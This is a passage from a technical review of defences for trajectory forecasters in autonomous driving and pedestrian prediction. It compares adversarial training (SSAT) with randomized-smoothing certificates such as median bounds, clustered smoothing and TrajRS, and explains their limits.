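The extra weight probably applies rarely, because in the 2022 version the original model predicted the wrong manoeuvre in only 8.5% of cases under the lateral attack. SSAT reduced this to 1.2% when trained on the ADE or lateral attack, and to 2.8% when trained on the longitudinal one. Attacks that target the manoeuvre itself can do much more damage. The black-box attack by Li and colleagues changed the predicted intention in 41 to 81% of cases on other forecasters, with shifts below 0.45 m. SSAT's labels have not yet been tested against an attack of that kind.

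### Average results

Jiao and colleagues trained a separate model against each of the three goals. The table gives their results on Argoverse 1 for three-second forecasts. Each row for a defended model shows the average over the three training goals.

| Training | ADE under attack | Lateral error under attack | Longitudinal error under attack | Clean ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.17 m | 1.66 m | 3.78 m | 1.43 m |
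| Standard adversarial | 3.79 m | 0.67 m | 2.44 m | 1.67 m |
| SSAT | 3.51 m | 0.61 m | 1.76 m | 1.75 m |
| SSAT with MixUp | 3.73 m | 0.72 m | 2.13 m | 1.64 m |

Standard adversarial training gives a lower ADE under attack than the filtering and augmentation methods from the same paper. SSAT lowers that error by another 7% and the longitudinal error by 28%, but raises ADE on clean data by 8 cm.

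The MixUp variant trains on blends of attacked and clean scenes in a ratio of two to one. This brings SSAT's clean error down to about that of standard training, which makes the comparison under attack fairer. SSAT's advantage in ADE under attack is then only 2% on Argoverse 1, but 9% on Argoverse 2 and 14% on Apolloscape, so the method may be more useful than it appears from Argoverse 1 alone. On Apolloscape, SSAT without MixUp had a lateral error under attack of 0.41 m, compared with 1.15 m for standard training, and both had a clean error of 1.87 m.

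### Transfer between goals

The averages combine attacks that a model trained on with attacks that it did not. Separated, the Argoverse 1 results are:

| Training goal | Method | ADE under attack | Lateral error under attack | Longitudinal error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | LaneGCN | 5.17 m | 1.58 m | 3.59 m |
| None | LaneGCN with autoencoder | 5.16 m | 1.66 m | 3.78 m |
| ADE | Standard | 3.76 m | 0.83 m | 2.66 m |
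| ADE | SSAT | 3.24 m | 0.73 m | 1.45 m |
| Lateral | Standard | 4.28 m | 0.59 m | 3.01 m |
| Lateral | SSAT | 4.02 m | 0.59 m | 2.52 m |
| Longitudinal | Standard | 3.33 m | 0.60 m | 1.64 m |
| Longitudinal | SSAT | 3.28 m | 0.52 m | 1.30 m |

Training against any one of the three goals helps against all three, so no result here is as bad as that for elastic distortions. Transfer is weakest from lateral training, which lowers the longitudinal error by only 16% under the standard method. This makes sense because steering and speed are largely separate aspects of a path.

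SSAT transfers better than standard training, though unevenly. On goals that a model did not train on, SSAT's error is 4% lower than standard training's under the ADE attack, 13% lower under the lateral attack and 30% lower under the longitudinal attack.

The labels account for less of this improvement than the method's name suggests. Jiao and colleagues also trained a version that keeps the autoencoder and its distributions but uses no labels. When trained on the ADE attack, this version had a longitudinal error of 1.49 m, compared with 2.66 m for standard training and 1.45 m for full SSAT, so the labels added almost nothing. They reduced ADE more, from 3.48 m to 3.24 m. When trained on the longitudinal attack, the version without labels did slightly worse than standard training against the other two attack goals, with errors of 3.40 and 0.61 m, so the labels account for the whole improvement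 there.

Part of the benefit may come from compressing 128 features into ten numbers, which Jiao and colleagues expect to filter out high-frequency noise. They do not report results for a version with ten plain Gaussian numbers, which would show whether dividing them into headway, manoeuvre and remainder matters.

An attacker can choose whichever goal works best, so averages across goals can overstate how well a defense works. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a benchmark of 16 image classifiers in which worst-case robustness across attacks was below random guessing, even where average robustness had improved. The forecasters here are not nearly that bad. When trained on longitudinal attacks, standard training and SSAT both cut ADE under attack by 36%, measured on the goal against which each model improves least.

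### The longitudinal oddity

Under the ADE attack, a model with standard training on the longitudinal attack has an ADE of 3.33 m, while a model trained on the ADE attack itself has an ADE of 3.76 m. If PGD always found the worst perturbation and training made full use of it, the model trained on the ADE attack should do at least as well as the other.

Most of the error in these forecasts is in speed. The attack on undefended LaneGCN moves the forecast 3.59 m longitudinally but only 1.58 m laterally, so a model that resists longitudinal attacks has already removed most of the weakness an ADE attack can exploit. This explains why the defence transfers well to the ADE attack, but not why it works better than training on that attack.

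A weak ADE attack would explain this result. Suppose a car in slow traffic will move 5 m and the forecaster predicts 4 m. The ADE attack follows the gradient that increases the error, so it pushes the forecast backward. The forecaster is unlikely to predict that the car reverses, so the error can reach only about 5 m. The longitudinal attack always pushes forward, so it first reduces the error to zero, then perhaps carries the forecast on to 12 m, an error of 7 m. The longitudinal attack can thus find a worse perturbation, even as measured by ADE, because it does not get stuck behind the car's true position.

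The settings in the supplement by Jiao and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. The ADE attack limits each change to 0.2 and takes 20 steps, while the longitudinal and lateral attacks both have a limit of 0.3 and take 20 and 40 steps respectively. If these limits are in metres and apply to each coordinate, no position can move by more than about 0.42 m, so the paper's 1 m cap on all three attacks never takes effect, and the ADE attack searches the smallest region. The step size is 0.01, so 20 steps can shift a coordinate by at most 0.2 under the usual sign rule, and a longitudinal attack that starts from unaltered positions could not reach its limit of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues ran up to 100 iterations.

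Kang and colleagues warn against this sort of comparison. They matched the strengths of their attacks over a range of sizes. For most attacks, they used 10 steps in training and 50 in testing, to make sure the test attack had converged. When they deliberately mismatched the ranges, two of the attacks looked stronger than in the full results.

Chance may also play a part. Jiao and colleagues report one figure for each setting, without the spread over repeated runs, and the 2022 version reports that models began to overfit after about 8,000 training samples whichever attack they trained on. The oddity disappears with SSAT, where ADE training gives 3.24 m and longitudinal training gives 3.28 m. Perhaps the headway and manoeuvre labels provide the directional information that the ADE attack lacks.

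To check whether the ADE attack is too weak, one could measure the ADE that the longitudinal perturbations cause, then rerun the ADE attack from those perturbations with more steps. If either step gave a higher ADE than the original attack found, every figure in the ADE column would understate the true worst case, for SSAT as well as for standard training.

The choice of training goal matters more here than the choice of method. The standard model's ADE under attack ranges from 3.33 to 4.28 m depending on the goal, while switching to SSAT with the same goal lowers it by 0.05 to 0.52 m. Jiao and colleagues did not try training on several goals at once, which is an obvious next step. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes a precedent from image classification, where fine-tuning on two types of perturbation gave robustness to a whole family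 of perturbations. However, Tramèr and Boneh found that models trained on several attacks were less robust than models trained on each attack alone.

### When mixing in clean scenes helps

The average for MixUp also hides large differences between training goals.

| Training goal | Clean ADE, SSAT | Clean ADE, with MixUp | ADE under attack, SSAT | ADE under attack, with MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
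| ADE | 1.85 m | 1.62 m | 3.24 m | 3.61 m |
| Lateral | 1.65 m | 1.64 m | 4.02 m | 4.23 m |
| Longitudinal | 1.65 m | 1.67 m | 3.28 m | 3.35 m |

With ADE training, MixUp reduces the clean error by 23 cm but increases the error under attack by 37 cm. With the other training goals, it reduces robustness with almost no gain in clean accuracy. After longitudinal training, it even raises the lateral error under attack from 0.52 to 0.75 m.

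SSAT trained on longitudinal attacks without MixUp looks like the best choice in these results. Its clean ADE is within 3 cm of the lowest among the defended models, and it is the best or nearly the best against every attack. Its clean error is still 15% above the undefended model's, and 62% of its forecasts on clean data end more than 2 m from the true endpoint, up from 53%.

### What counts as unseen

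Jiao and colleagues call an attack "unseen" if the model did not train on its goal. Only the goal is new, because all three attacks use PGD with full knowledge of the model and have the same stated cap of 1 m. A new search algorithm or a larger cap would be a harder test. The range of goals is also narrow. The lateral attack pushes forecasts only to the right and the longitudinal attack only forward, whereas Zhang and colleagues also pushed them left and backward. The cross-attack results therefore don't cover a car ahead that appears to be about to brake, one of the deceptions in their case studies.

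The supplement tests two more attack goals, again using PGD but with the cap raised to 1.5 m. SSAT is more robust to both than standard training is. One goal is FDE, which is the last term in the average that defines ADE. The other is the sum of the absolute errors in x and y, which at each step is between 1 and √2 times the Euclidean distance. Both are closely related to ADE, so these results add little evidence that the robustness transfers to a truly different goal.

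*EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) has since used the same latent code to attack forecasters. The method encodes a car's history as headway, manoeuvre and a Gaussian remainder, shifts these values, and decodes them into an altered history. On TNT, a forecaster that first predicts a destination and then a path to it, the attack succeeded in 88% of tests, compared with 72% for SA-Attack. The paper does not test the attack on SSAT, which would show whether the labels protect the features they describe.

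## Certified bounds around a forecast

RobustTraj and SSAT are empirical defenses, so a better attack could do more damage than the ones tested. Randomized smoothing bounds how far any attack up to a chosen size can move the forecast. It runs an existing forecaster on many noisy copies of the history and combines the outputs. If an attack changes the history by an L2 norm of at most R, the smoothed forecast provably stays inside a box around the smoothed forecast for the unchanged history.

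### Moving a cloud of noise

The proof relies on the overlap between a Gaussian distribution and a slightly shifted copy of it. Repeatedly adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of a history X produces a cloud of noisy copies centred on X. The forecaster predicts an endpoint to the left of a given line for some share p of these copies. An attacker who changes X by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so p cannot change much.

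Cohen and colleagues worked out the exact limit for image classifiers. The copies with a leftward endpoint fill some region in the space of histories. The network determines the shape of that region, which is far too complicated to compute, so the proof uses the worst possible shape. Of all regions that hold a share p of the old cloud, it finds the one that holds the least of the new cloud. A point z is more or less common in the new cloud than in the old by the factor

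$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-X)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

which depends only on how far z lies from X in the direction of δ. The worst region therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and lies on the side that the cloud is leaving. Only the noise along δ matters for such a region, and that noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian.

Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, so that Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69. The flat boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from X, and the attack brings the cloud's centre ‖δ‖ closer to it. Reversing the direction gives the largest possible share. For any change of size R or less, the new share p′ therefore satisfies

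$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac R\sigma\Big)\ \le\ p'\ \le\ \Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac R\sigma\Big)$$

Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the result depends only on the length of δ, and the guarantee is therefore in the L2 norm. The argument makes no assumption about the network and holds even when its outputs are random, so it applies to forecasters that sample latent codes.

For a classifier, a label that wins a share p of the noisy copies keeps its majority as long as R is below σΦ⁻¹(p), which is about 0.26 when σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the classifier's actual decision region might be the worst-case one.

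### The median bound

A forecast consists of coordinates, so a majority vote over noisy copies of the input doesn't work. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) solved this problem for object detectors, whose outputs include the corner coordinates of boxes around objects in an image. It takes the median of each coordinate over the noisy copies.

Suppose R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.2 m, so that R/σ = 0.5. Let u be the 69th percentile of the noisy outputs for one coordinate, which means that a share Φ(0.5) of them lies below u. After an attack of size R or less, the share below u is still at least Φ(0.5 − 0.5) = 50%. At least half the outputs are then below u, so their median cannot exceed it. The same argument from the other side shows that the median cannot fall below the 31st percentile. In general, with q for the percentiles of the outputs around X,

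$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X)\ \le\ \operatorname{median}(X+\delta)\ \le\ q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)$$

If the noisy outputs follow a Gaussian centered at 2 m with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, the bounds are 1.25 and 2.75 m. For Gaussian outputs with standard deviation s, the bounds are the median plus or minus sR/σ.

Smoothing helps only where a forecaster responds irregularly, with jumps that the noise can even out. It does not help a forecaster that simply repeats a pedestrian's last step 12 times. Its predicted endpoint is 13x₀ − 12x₋₁, where x₀ is the present position and x₋₁ the one before. Noise in the two positions gives the endpoint a standard deviation of σ√(13² + 12²) ≈ 17.7σ. The bound is then ±17.7R, because σ cancels out, or ±1.77 m for R = 0.1 m. An attacker can reach this limit even without smoothing by moving the two positions in opposite directions, so the bound is tight but no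 better than the original forecaster's.

If the forecaster instead used the average speed over the last eight steps, the endpoint would be 2.5x₀ − 1.5x₋₈ and the bound would be ±0.29 m. The way a forecaster estimates speed can therefore affect the bound more than the smoothing around it does.

### The mean bound

Averaging the noisy outputs is the more obvious way to combine them, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. The formula needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on what the forecaster can output. If g is the mean over the noisy copies, the mean after an attack lies between

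$$l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{g-l}{u-l}\Big)\pm\frac R\sigma\Big)$$

If the output ranges from −10 to 10 m, a mean of 2 m lies 12/20 = 0.6 of the way up the range, and Φ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.25. With R/σ = 0.5 again, subtracting 0.5 gives −0.25, and Φ(−0.25) ≈ 0.40, which corresponds to −1.9 m. Adding 0.5 gives 0.75, and Φ(0.75) ≈ 0.77, which corresponds to 5.5 m. The bound on the mean is 7.4 m wide, compared with 1.5 m for the median in the example above.

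The bound is so wide because the formula uses only the mean of the outputs. Even if all the real outputs lie close to 2 m, the formula has to allow for a forecaster whose mean is also 2 m but which returns 10 m on 60% of the copies and −10 m on the other 40%. After rescaling to the interval from 0 to 1, the mean of this extreme forecaster is the probability that it returns 10 m, so the argument about shifted clouds applies to it directly.

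Chiang and colleagues point out that the bound's width also depends on where in the range the mean lies. With a mean of 9 m, the bound runs from 7.5 to 9.7 m, less than a third as wide as before. If the mean stays at 2 m but the range widens to ±20 m, the bound runs from −5.8 to 9.4 m. Without limits on the output, the formula gives no bound.

### Smoothing a pedestrian forecaster

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, were the first to apply these bounds to forecasters. They used Trajnet++, a benchmark of pedestrians in crowds, with 9 past and 12 future positions at intervals of 0.4 s. For each pedestrian, the procedure is:

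1. Make 100 copies of the history and add Gaussian noise to each, with σ between 0.08 and 0.4 m.
2. Run each copy through a denoiser, a network that removes much of the noise.
3. Run the forecaster on each denoised copy.
4. Take the median of the 100 outputs, separately for each coordinate at each future step.
5. Take the percentiles Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) of the same outputs as the lower and upper bounds.

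The certified bounds form a box around every predicted position, with larger boxes at later steps. The perturbation limit R is 0.1 m for the whole history of 18 coordinates. If all of them shift equally, each can move only 2.4 cm, far less than the budgets in most attack studies.

The proof for the mean variant requires limits on the forecaster's outputs, but a forecaster can normally predict a position any distance away. Bahari and colleagues therefore ran the forecaster on all the training histories, recorded the smallest and largest value of each output coordinate, and clipped later outputs to that range. The clipped forecaster can never predict a position outside the range, even for someone who runs faster than anyone in the training data. The mean variant gave considerably larger boxes than the median, so they used the median for their other experiments.

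A car in traffic has only the history it observed, which may already be altered. The guarantee still applies because distance is the same in both directions. If the true history lies within R of the observed one, the box computed from the observed history contains the smoothed forecast for the true history.

### Removing the noise again

Noise with σ = 0.2 m on positions 0.4 s apart changes a pedestrian's apparent speed by about √2 × 0.2/0.4 ≈ 0.7 m/s, roughly half of walking pace. A forecaster trained only on clean paths may respond erratically to such noisy histories. Cohen and colleagues had the same problem with image classifiers and trained them on noisy images. Bahari and colleagues instead leave the forecaster unchanged and pass its input through a denoiser first. The proof still applies because the denoiser and the forecaster together are just another function.

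Their denoiser is a small diffusion model. In training, it receives recorded paths with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise and learns to predict the noise. In use, σ determines the number of denoising steps, each of which removes part of the noise. The table compares how much noise remains after this denoiser and after simpler methods.

| Denoiser | Left of 0.08 m | Left of 0.24 m | Left of 0.40 m |
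|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 m | 0.24 m | 0.40 m |
| Fitted polynomial | 0.08 m | 0.22 m | 0.36 m |
| Moving average | 0.07 m | 0.18 m | 0.29 m |
| Wiener filter | 0.06 m | 0.16 m | 0.26 m |
| Diffusion model | 0.06 m | 0.14 m | 0.24 m |

The diffusion model does best, but only slightly better than the Wiener filter, a classical statistical method that Bahari and colleagues used in their 2024 version.

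The denoiser makes the boxes much smaller. Bahari and colleagues measure a box by half its diagonal at the last step. With the noise level set to give an FDE of 1.2 m, the denoiser reduces this half-diagonal from 1.20 to 0.78 m, and at an FDE of 1.4 m, from 0.80 to 0.57 m. As the repeated-step forecaster suggests, this may be because a denoiser estimates each position from the path around it, so shifting two positions changes the apparent speed less. The 2025 comparison of box sizes tests only the diffusion model against no denoiser, but a Wiener filter would probably give much of the same reduction.

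Denoised histories still differ somewhat from real ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that a similar mismatch in images makes classifiers less accurate, and corrects for it by training the classifier to withstand the errors the denoiser introduces. The method improved certified accuracy on three image benchmarks. Bahari and colleagues trained their denoiser separately from the forecasters, so training the forecasters to withstand the denoiser's errors might tighten their boxes further.

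### Several predicted paths

When a forecaster returns K paths, the procedure treats them as one long output, taking the median and bounds of path 1 across the 100 copies, then those of path 2, and so on. Bahari and colleagues report the smallest certified FDE among the K paths. A path's certified FDE is the distance from the true endpoint to the farthest point of its box. No attack within R can push the best-of-K FDE above the reported value, because the FDE of the path with that certified FDE cannot exceed it.

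This works only if path 7 represents the same kind of manoeuvre in every copy. That is plausible for a forecaster with a fixed output for each path, but AgentFormer uses random codes, so one would have to reuse the same codes for every copy. Otherwise, the median of path 7 would combine unrelated manoeuvres.

When there were several paths, the 2024 version instead picked the one closest to the true future in each noisy copy and then combined the picks. A car cannot do this on the road because the true future is still unknown. *TrajRS* criticizes Bahari and colleagues for certifying only the best path. That criticism fits the 2024 version, but the later version computes bounds for all K paths and needs the true future only for scoring.

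With 20 paths, the smoothed version of EqMotion, the most closely studied forecaster, has a best-of-20 FDE of 0.39 m and a certified value of 1.38 m. With a single path, the FDE is 1.13 m and the certified value is 2.07 m. The boxes are also smaller with 20 paths, with a half-diagonal of 0.64 m instead of 0.99 m, presumably because each path stays with one manoeuvre and varies less under noise.

### Accuracy and box size

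Bahari and colleagues smoothed four pre-2025 forecasters. Social-Force is a set of hand-written rules, while D-Pool, AutoBot and EqMotion are neural networks. Smoothing with the least noise raised the forecasters' FDE by 1 to 6%. More noise shrank the boxes but made the forecasts less accurate. The table gives their main comparison, for single-path forecasts.

| Forecaster | FDE, original | FDE, smoothed | Certified FDE | Collision rate, smoothed | Certified collision rate |
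|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 m | 1.26 m | 2.27 m | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate forecaster need not be the most robust, because EqMotion has the lowest ordinary error but D-Pool has the lowest certified error. The table alone is weak evidence for this. D-Pool's FDE rose by 8%, more than any forecaster's did at the smallest noise level, so its row must come from a higher noise level, and more noise by itself shrinks the box. Their plots of error against box size are more convincing, because D-Pool has smaller boxes than the other networks at the same FDE, for FDEs up to about 1.25 m.

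The collision rate is the share of scenes in which the predicted path runs into a neighbour's recorded path. The certified rate is the share in which a neighbour enters the box. In a crowd, a box that extends about a metre from its centre will often contain somebody, so a robot that avoided every box would frequently have nowhere to go.

These certified rates overstate what an attacker could achieve, partly because of the box's shape. The bound on each coordinate assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on that coordinate, but an attacker cannot do this for both coordinates at once. For the forecaster that repeats the last step, the reachable endpoints form a disc with a radius of 1.77 m, while the corners of the box are 2.5 m from its centre.

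All these figures apply when only one pedestrian's history is altered. If the noise and the possible changes extend to everyone in the scene, the half-diagonal for EqMotion grows from 0.99 to 1.21 m at the same FDE, because each forecast also depends on the neighbours' paths.

### Attacks, navigation and running time

The supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* compares the certificate with an actual attack on part of the dataset. PGD with an L2 limit of 0.1 m raised the FDE of the original EqMotion from 1.12 to 1.73 m. The smoothed version had a certified FDE of 1.87 m on the same data, so its guaranteed worst case is only 8% above the undefended forecaster's error under this one attack.

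This does not show that smoothing reduced the damage. The original forecaster's true worst case is at least 1.73 m, and the comparison omits the smoothed forecaster's error under attack, which could be anywhere up to 1.87 m. Schumann and colleagues measure error under attack directly, without computing a certificate. In one scene shown by Bahari and colleagues, PGD moves the original forecast by more than 2 m, but the smoothed forecast stays inside its box.

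The best smoothed detector that Chiang and colleagues built had an average precision of 32%, but they could certify only 4%. A 20-step attack of the certified size reduced the share of objects the detector found by just 1.1%. They infer that the bound is quite loose, though the attack estimated its gradients from only five noisy samples and may have been weak.

Bahari and colleagues also tested whether their denoiser helps a robot move through a simulated crowd. They trained a navigation network to imitate an expert policy over 5,000 simulated episodes. Without noise, the robot collided in 13.1% of runs. Adding noise of size 0.2 to its input raised the collision rate to 21.0%. The denoiser lowered it to 15.1%, removing about three quarters of the increase. The experiment used random noise and left out the medians and the bounds, so its results are evidence only for the denoiser.

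Smoothed EqMotion took 0.10 s per forecast on a graphics card from 2020, compared with 0.07 s for the original. The increase is small because the card can process the 100 copies in parallel. Computation still grows about a hundredfold, which could matter in a car that forecasts for many road users and needs the same hardware for perception.

### What 100 samples can guarantee

The theorem uses the percentiles of outputs from infinitely many noisy copies. With 100 copies, the 69th smallest output only estimates the 69th percentile and falls below it about half the time. The upper bound is then too low, and the guarantee for that coordinate fails.

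Chiang and colleagues correct for this by taking a more extreme output. The number of copies that fall below the true percentile follows a binomial distribution, here with a mean of 69 and a standard deviation of 4.6. Being 99.9% sure that the upper bound is high enough requires using the 84th smallest output instead of the 69th. The lower bound uses the 17th smallest. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, this nearly doubles the width of the box. They drew 2,000 copies and required 99.999% confidence.

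The algorithm in Bahari and colleagues' supplement computes the bounds directly from the percentile formula and takes no confidence level as input. Unless their code adds a correction, the published boxes are estimates of the certified bounds and may be too small. Doubling a box's half-diagonal of about 1 m would raise EqMotion's certified FDE from 2.07 m to about 3 m. Bahari and colleagues fault TrajPAC, an earlier verification method, for using more than 30,000 samples and giving only a probabilistic guarantee, but any bound computed from samples is also probabilistic.

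A 12-step forecast has 48 limits, an upper and a lower one for each of its 24 coordinates. If each limit has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 4.8%.

More samples largely solve the problem. With 10,000 copies, the correction for 99.9% confidence widens the box by only about 8%. *TrajRS* uses 10,000 copies and a confidence bound in its main experiments. Processing that many copies is practical when comparing forecasters offline, but probably too slow for a car that must recompute its forecasts several times a second.

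### When the median mixes manoeuvres

Chiang and colleagues prefer the median to the mean partly because the median is always a value the network produced, whereas the mean may fall between two outputs. This holds for each coordinate separately, but combining the medians of the coordinates can give a point that appears in no forecast.

Suppose a pedestrian reaches a crossing. On 40% of the noisy copies, the forecaster predicts that she will walk straight on and end at (0, 6), 6 m ahead. On 30% it predicts a left turn ending at (−5, 2), and on 30% a right turn ending at (5, 2). The median of the first coordinate is 0 and the median of the second is 2, so in the smoothed forecast she walks straight on but stops after 2 m, at (0, 2), which the forecaster did not predict on any of the copies.

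The certified box does not reveal the problem. With R/σ = 0.5, it runs from (0, 2) to (0, 6) and contains neither turn, although the forecaster predicts a turn for 60% of the copies. The box is correct because no attack within R can move the median outside it, but a planner that treated it as the set of likely endpoints would leave no room for a turn. *TrajRS* avoids such mixtures by returning one complete predicted path.

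*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the manoeuvres separate by sorting the noisy outputs into clusters. It discards the extreme values in each cluster and averages the rest. The smoothed forecaster then returns one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to that cluster's share of the outputs. The certificate gives a minimum probability that the result falls inside one of several boxes, one per cluster. Unlike Bahari and colleagues' algorithm, it corrects for the limited number of samples.

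Figueiredo and colleagues tested three kinds of smoothing on the simulated left turns that Schumann and colleagues had used, with a forecaster called TrajFlow. The other driver either turns in front of the self-driving car or waits. The self-driving car went ahead whenever the forecast gave at least a 95% probability of waiting, and the decision counted as risky if the other driver turned. The decision was risky in 7.5% of 200 scenes with mean smoothing, 16.5% with trimmed smoothing (which discards extreme outputs before averaging, without clusters) and 2.5% with clusters. Trimming may do worst because it discards a less common manoeuvre as if it were an error. The median is the extreme case of trimming, so median smoothing may have the same problem.

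Part of the improvement comes from greater caution. A car that always waited would have a risk rate of zero, so the rates would be more informative alongside a count of how often each version went ahead when it was safe. The certificate's guaranteed probability can also fall as the number of clusters grows, and the outcome depends on the clustering method. The driving test added noise to the accelerations and curvatures that produce the path, so the certified radius is a limit on changes to those controls and does not convert directly to metres.

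### The forecast and the true future

A certified box contains the smoothed forecast under every permitted change to the history, but it may not contain the pedestrian's actual future position. Single-path EqMotion has an average FDE of 1.13 m, and its boxes have an average half-diagonal of 0.99 m, so the true endpoint probably lies outside the box in many scenes.

A tight box can even be a sign of a bad forecaster. A forecaster that ignores the history and always predicts the same endpoint has a box of zero size, because no attack can change its prediction. Heavy noise moves a smoothed forecaster toward this behavior. Bahari and colleagues show an example in which σ = 0.32 m gives a small box around a poor forecast, while σ = 0.16 m gives a better balance between box size and accuracy. Certified FDE penalizes such a forecaster because it measures the distance to the true endpoint, but it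 can't be computed until that endpoint is known.

Conformal prediction is another way to put a region around a forecast, and it uses true futures to set the region's size. Suppose a designer sets aside 999 scenes and measures the forecaster's final error in each. If the 900th smallest error is 2.4 m, a circle of that radius around the next forecast contains the true endpoint with a probability of at least 90%. This requires no assumption about the network, but the new scene must come from the same distribution as the 999. An attack violates that condition because the attacker chooses the history deliberately.

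| | Randomized smoothing | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What the region contains | The smoothed forecast | The true future |
| When the guarantee holds | For every change up to R, in each scene | On average over scenes like those set aside |
| What breaks it | A change larger than R | An attack, or unfamiliar traffic |
| Region for a forecaster that always gives the same answer | Zero size | Large |

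The two guarantees can be combined by adding their distances. Suppose the designer finds the 2.4 m radius using the smoothed forecaster on unaltered histories, and the certified box around a new forecast extends at most 1 m from it. An attack within R can move the forecast by at most 1 m, so a circle of radius 3.4 m around the forecast contains the true endpoint with at least 90% probability, apart from the sampling error in the box. The sum is valid for perception errors but not for an attacker who physically moves along the altered path, because the true future may also change.

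## Certifying that a forecast stays within a safety distance

A certified box can be small even when the original forecast is wrong. *TrajRS*, the 2026 certificate for pedestrian forecasts, instead sets a safety distance s and counts a forecast as safe if it lies within s of the pedestrian's actual path. This turns forecasting into a classification problem with two labels, safe and unsafe, so the smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies almost unchanged.

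### Best path or every path

A forecaster that returns K paths can be safe in two senses, and *TrajRS* defines both. Let D be a distance between two paths, such as ADE, and Y the true future. For every altered scene X′ in which no road user's history has changed by more than R, the two conditions amount to

$$\text{best path: }\ \min_k D\big(\hat Y^{(k)}(X'),Y\big)\le s,\qquad \text{every path: }\ \max_k D\big(\hat Y^{(k)}(X'),Y\big)\le s$$

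The best-path condition is as lenient as best-of-K error. The every-path condition is much stricter and can be unsuitable for a forecaster that covers several manoeuvres. For example, the pedestrian at the crossing may end up at (0, 6), (−5, 2) or (5, 2). If she turns left, the endpoint predicted for the right turn is 10 m from her true position. A forecaster that includes both turns then fails at any s below 10 m, while one that predicted only the left turn would pass.

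In the *TrajRS* experiments, certifying every path works well when the safety distance s is fairly large. When s is small, the spread of manoeuvres makes certification harder, and the method may need more samples.

If the safety distance s is too large, even a poor forecaster can count as safe. Someone who walks at 1.3 m/s for 4.8 seconds is, on average over that time, about 3.4 m from the starting point. At s = 5 m, a forecaster that always predicts that people will stand still would therefore count as safe.

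### Counting safe forecasts

In outline, the certificate for one recorded scene takes five steps.

1. Make n copies of the scene and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the histories.
2. Run the forecaster on each copy.
3. Compare each forecast with the recorded future and count the safe ones.
4. Compute a lower confidence limit p for the probability that a noisy copy gives a safe forecast.
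5. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, certify nothing.

Suppose σ is 0.3 m and 970 of 1,000 copies give safe forecasts. Using the observed share of 0.97 as p would give a radius of 0.56 m, but the true probability could be somewhat lower. If the designer accepts a 0.05% risk of setting the lower limit p too high, p is about 0.948 and the radius falls to 0.49 m.

The same formula shows that the every-path condition is much stricter than the best-path condition. Suppose a forecaster draws 20 paths independently, and each has a 99% chance of being safe. All 20 are safe in 82% of cases, which gives a radius of 0.27 m before any correction for sampling. At 97% per path the radius falls to 0.03 m, and at 96% there is no certificate. These changes would hardly affect the result under the best-path condition.

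*TrajRS* tests the method on two standard collections of pedestrian recordings, ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset, and obtains certificates for every forecaster it smooths. The size of the certified radius matters more than the existence of a certificate, because a positive radius requires only that p exceed one half. That size depends heavily on choices unrelated to the forecaster.

### The ceiling on the radius

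Suppose every one of the n copies gives a safe forecast. The lower confidence limit still cannot reach 1, because n successes never rule out a small chance of failure. With an accepted risk α of a wrong limit, Cohen and colleagues give the largest radius that sampling can certify as

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

For σ = 0.3 m and α = 0.05%, it grows very slowly.

| Noisy copies, all safe | Lower limit p | Largest radius |
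|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.927 | 0.44 m |
| 1,000 | 0.9924 | 0.73 m |
| 10,000 | 0.99924 | 0.95 m |
| 100,000 | 0.999924 | 1.14 m |

With 1,000 copies, a forecaster that is safe on every possible input gets a radius of 0.73 m, the ceiling for that number of copies. A forecaster that fails on one copy in 10,000 usually gets the same radius. When two forecasters both have average radii close to the ceiling, those averages are therefore little help in judging which is safer. For image classifiers, the share of certified images declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero at the ceiling.

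More noise raises the ceiling in proportion but makes the forecasts less accurate. Noise of 0.3 m already changes a pedestrian's apparent speed by about 1.1 m/s, which is close to walking pace. Cohen and colleagues found the same trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. For a radius of 3, they needed σ = 1, and the classifier labelled only 44% correctly.

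### What the certificate leaves open

Step 3 needs the recorded future, so a car cannot run the procedure while driving. The certificate is a tool for audits, in which a designer reports the share of test scenes that are certified at a given radius. That share does not certify the forecast for a pedestrian now in front of the car.

The theorem shows that more than half of the noisy forecasts remain safe after any attack within R. It does not guarantee that the single path returned by the smoothed forecaster is safe, because that path may be one of the others.

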